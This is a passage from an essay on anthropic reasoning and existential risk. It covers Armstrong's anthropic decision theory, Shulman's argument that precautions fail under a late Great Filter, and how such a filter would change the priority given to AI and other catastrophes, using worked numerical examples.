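This argument is convincing, with one reservation that Thomas acknowledges. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, so a firm believer in SSA will say that a person's identity or birth rank is evidence about eruptions. Thomas replies with the principle, described earlier, that people should match their confidence to known chances. Anyone who rejects that principle still faces the Doomsday Argument, which was already in dispute, but the anthropic shadow adds no further reason for pessimism.

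Survival is evidence of safety only from dangers that we have faced. Thomas calculates that the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has lasted favour a natural extinction rate of 1 in 100 million per year over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. Those years contained no machine superintelligence, so they are not evidence about the transition. The years since capable AI appeared are only weak evidence. If one theory gives present systems a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year and another gives them 10 per cent, three years of survival favour the safer theory by only 1.33 to 1. If the danger begins only when machines far exceed us, we should have expected to survive until now whatever the later risk, so our survival is no reason to change the 10 per cent estimate.

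### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Perhaps people could decide what to do without first agreeing on what to believe. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) uses only the probabilities an outsider would assign, what a person cares about, and the fact that people in the same position who reason the same way will make the same choice. It doesn't use the probability of being one observer rather than another.

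In his version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty can buy a coupon each time she wakes. It costs x pounds and pays one pound if the coin landed tails, in which case she wakes twice and buys twice. If she adds up the gains from all her awakenings, her expected profit is

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should pay up to 67 pence. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, it is

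½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

and she should stop at 50 pence. These are the prices that SIA and SSA would recommend, yet both versions of Beauty believe that the coin was fair. They differ only in what they want.

Armstrong then turns to doomsday. Suppose that an event X, with probability p, would ensure humanity's survival, so that Ω people live in total instead of a smaller number ω. Another event Y has the same probability but nothing to do with survival. A person can have a coupon that pays one pound on X or a coupon that pays one pound on Y. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being, has no preference, because a pound does equal good in either case. An average utilitarian divides the pound by the number of people who ever live:

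Value of the X coupon = p/Ω

Value of the Y coupon = p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

The second is always larger. In the running example, where p is 0.9, Ω is 125 trillion and ω is 125 billion, the Y coupon is worth about 101 times as much.

The total utilitarian would pay up to 90 pence for the coupon on survival, and the average utilitarian about 0.9 pence. Someone who had accepted the doomsday shift and thought survival 0.9 per cent likely would offer the same 0.9 pence. But the average utilitarian thinks survival is 90 per cent likely, and bids low because one pound hardly raises average utility in a world with 125 trillion people. Armstrong calls this a quirk of average utilitarianism and doesn't see it as a reason to fear extinction.

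It is harder to say how selfish people should bet, because the answer depends on what they count as themselves. Imagine that nobody knows their birth rank and that everyone who ever lives can buy a coupon that pays one pound if humanity survives. A total utilitarian should pay up to 99.99 pence, because there would be a thousand times as many winners if humanity survives as losers if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about their own gain, and assumes they would have existed in either case, should pay up to 90 pence, even though they agree with the total utilitarian on every fact. Armstrong shows that a selfish person who identifies with one particular body, which might never have existed, bets like the total utilitarian. Once people know their rank, the selfish person and the total utilitarian both seem to have reason to pay up to 90 pence, because each is considering one pound for one person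 who exists either way.

In practice, this means the Doomsday Argument should change the decisions only of people who want to maximise average well-being over the whole of history, and hardly anyone who works on the transition wants that. Everyone else can act on the ordinary 10 per cent. But the theory does not determine what to believe, so a parent who wants to know how likely their children are to grow old would learn only the right price for a coupon. The 10 per cent also has to come from outside the theory, and Armstrong leaves open how people with different aims should divide the gains when they cooperate.

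### Shulman's argument that precautions fail

A severe late filter would also give us reason to doubt our precautions. If almost every civilisation at our stage fails, many of them presumably saw the danger and took precautions that didn't work. The EA Forum's reference entry on the Great Filter quotes Carl Shulman's conclusion that adopting a precaution is itself strong evidence that it will fail. He compares our position to an old story in which Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow, and the man flees to Aleppo, where Death had always expected to find him.

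The argument is easy to put in numbers. The civilisations that take a precaution and get through cannot outnumber all those that get through, so

P(getting through | precaution) ≤ P(getting through) / P(precaution)

Suppose that half of Hanson's filter is still ahead, so that about 1 in 100 billion civilisations at our stage expands. If one in ten takes a certain precaution, each of those has at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of expanding. A precaution can work half the time only if no more than 1 civilisation in 50 billion takes it. Knowing about the Great Filter is certainly more common than that, since the reasoning requires only a telescope and some arithmetic.

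The formula is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. A precaution that everybody takes may still be necessary, and dropping it would only make things worse. Shulman allows that a strategy might improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail. More importantly, the limit applies only if there is a severe late filter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of such a filter, and that without one a precaution would cut the chance of failing the transition from 10 per cent to 5. Even if the precaution is useless against a late filter, it adds 0.8 × 5, or 4 percentage points, to our chance of survival. Shulman's argument reduces the precaution's value by a fifth, and would justify giving up only for someone already certain of a severe late filter.

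*The Great Filter isn't magic either*, a forum post, adds that a late filter must work through ordinary causes, which we can look for. If people who take the filter seriously don't run the world and are never likely to, other civilisations may have been just as careless, and a serious effort might be rarer than Shulman's argument suggests. We would be best placed if powerful people took the filter seriously and we had evidence that persuading them had been very hard, though success would itself be evidence that it was not so hard. Even so, according to the post, each achievement that would be improbable under a late filter should shift our confidence towards other explanations of the empty sky. Twenty independent observations, each twice as likely if the filter is behind us, would offset odds of a million to one in favour of a late filter. This is a good reply to fatalism but weaker grounds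 for optimism, because political attention to the filter would have to be as rare as one civilisation in billions, and nothing about human politics suggests that it is.

### Uncommon strategies and refuges

The EA Forum entry concludes that people who fear a late filter should favour strategies they expect other civilisations to have overlooked. Such strategies are hard to find, since any idea that occurs to us because it is sensible will have occurred to others for the same reason. The remaining candidates are ideas that depend on some accident of our history.

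Choosing at random is one way around this. According to *Death in Damascus*, the standard reply to the story is for the man to choose his city by chance. *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, another forum post, applies this to the filter, arguing that if every sensible plan has failed, a civilisation should pick its plan at random. According to the post, this could backfire, because civilisations that all chose randomly might all have perished for that reason. Its remedy, which Turchin also describes, is to toss a coin to decide between a random plan and the most promising one.

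Tossing a coin to decide between the most promising plan and a random one would considerably reduce the chance of survival if the filter is behind us. Suppose that, in that case, the most promising plan gives a 90 per cent chance of surviving the transition and a random plan gives 50 per cent. The coin toss lowers the chance from 90 to 70 per cent. If a severe late filter has a probability of 20 per cent, this loss comes to 16 percentage points overall. In return, the civilisation gains a slightly better chance against a filter that stops nearly every civilisation, including those that toss coins. Choosing at random makes sense only between plans that look about equally good.

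Refuges, which Hanson came to favour after seeing Grace's argument, are a more practical proposal. A well-stocked shelter could carry a few thousand people through an engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter. But refuges are an obvious idea, so Shulman's limit applies to them, and if late filters are severe, refuges have not been enough. A better reason to build them is that they would help against ordinary disasters even if the filter is entirely behind us. They would help much less against a hostile superintelligence, which could look for the people inside.

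### When a late filter changes the ranking of risks

The doomsday shift raises the probability of all early endings together, so it gives no reason to work on one danger instead of another. A late filter does give such a reason because, as explained earlier, some dangers, such as asteroids and machines that expand, are poor candidates for the filter. The EA Forum entry says that a late filter must be compatible with our existence. Grace notes that this excludes any disaster that would destroy everyone in the observable universe at once. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concludes that the silence should lower the share of existential risk that we attribute to AI.

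How far the Great Filter argument lowers hostile machines' share of the total risk depends on how probable a late filter is. Suppose that, if the filter is behind us, hostile machines that expand into space have a 10 per cent chance of ending human control, and dangers that would leave nothing visible from space, such as engineered diseases, have a 2 per cent chance. If a severe filter is ahead, one of these silent dangers is almost certain to stop us. The silent dangers are then more probable overall than a takeover by expanding machines if the probability of a severe late filter exceeds about 7 per cent.

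But the most probable danger is not always the best one to work on. Suppose that, if the filter is behind us, a given effort could halve either the risk from AI or the risk from the silent dangers. Working on AI would remove 5 percentage points of risk, while working on the silent dangers would remove 1. If a severe late filter is ahead, Shulman's argument implies that neither effort would achieve much. AI therefore remains the better choice unless a severe late filter is certain.

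The silent dangers take priority only if there is a late filter that we could do something about. This is possible if few civilisations have reached our stage, because each could then have had a fair chance of getting through without survivors filling the sky. Suppose that one in ten gets through this milder filter, and that the same effort, spent on the silent dangers, would double that chance. If the filter exists, the effort would add 10 percentage points to our chance of getting through. The silent dangers become the better choice once the probability of such a filter is above about 29 per cent. These numbers are invented, but anyone with better ones could do the same calculation.

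Armstrong's theory changes the calculation for an altruist who values life wherever it arises. If 100 billion civilisations face a severe filter and reason much as we do, they will make the same choice we do. A precaution that doubled each one's chance of survival, from 1 in 100 billion to 2 in 100 billion, would then add one expanding civilisation to the universe on average. Halving a 10 per cent risk for a single civilisation would add only a twentieth of one. Such an altruist therefore has a reason to work on severe late filters, even though the work will almost certainly fail to save our own civilisation. The argument depends on a precaution that would double the chance, and nobody has proposed one with evidence that it would.

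*The Great Filter isn’t magic either* recommends that anyone who wants to work on late filters examine the dangers whose probabilities are most uncertain, even over those that look most probable. Suppose the best estimate of the risk from nuclear war is 10 per cent. A study that lowers it to 5 per cent by showing that earlier work missed important facts makes nuclear war a better candidate for the filter, because more facts may be missing. A thorough study that raises it to 20 per cent makes nuclear war a worse candidate, because a filter needs a probability of something like 99.99 per cent and the study has all but excluded that. By this test, biotechnology should get higher priority because estimates of its dangers are poor, while the priority of asteroids should stay the same.

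AI still belongs on this list, and Turchin puts it first among the dangers that might threaten every civilisation. AI could help someone design a disease that kills everyone, or could enforce a permanent ban on leaving the planet. Either would leave the sky as empty as it is now. Someone persuaded of a late filter should therefore worry more about what people might do with machines that never leave Earth than about machines that would spread through the galaxy.
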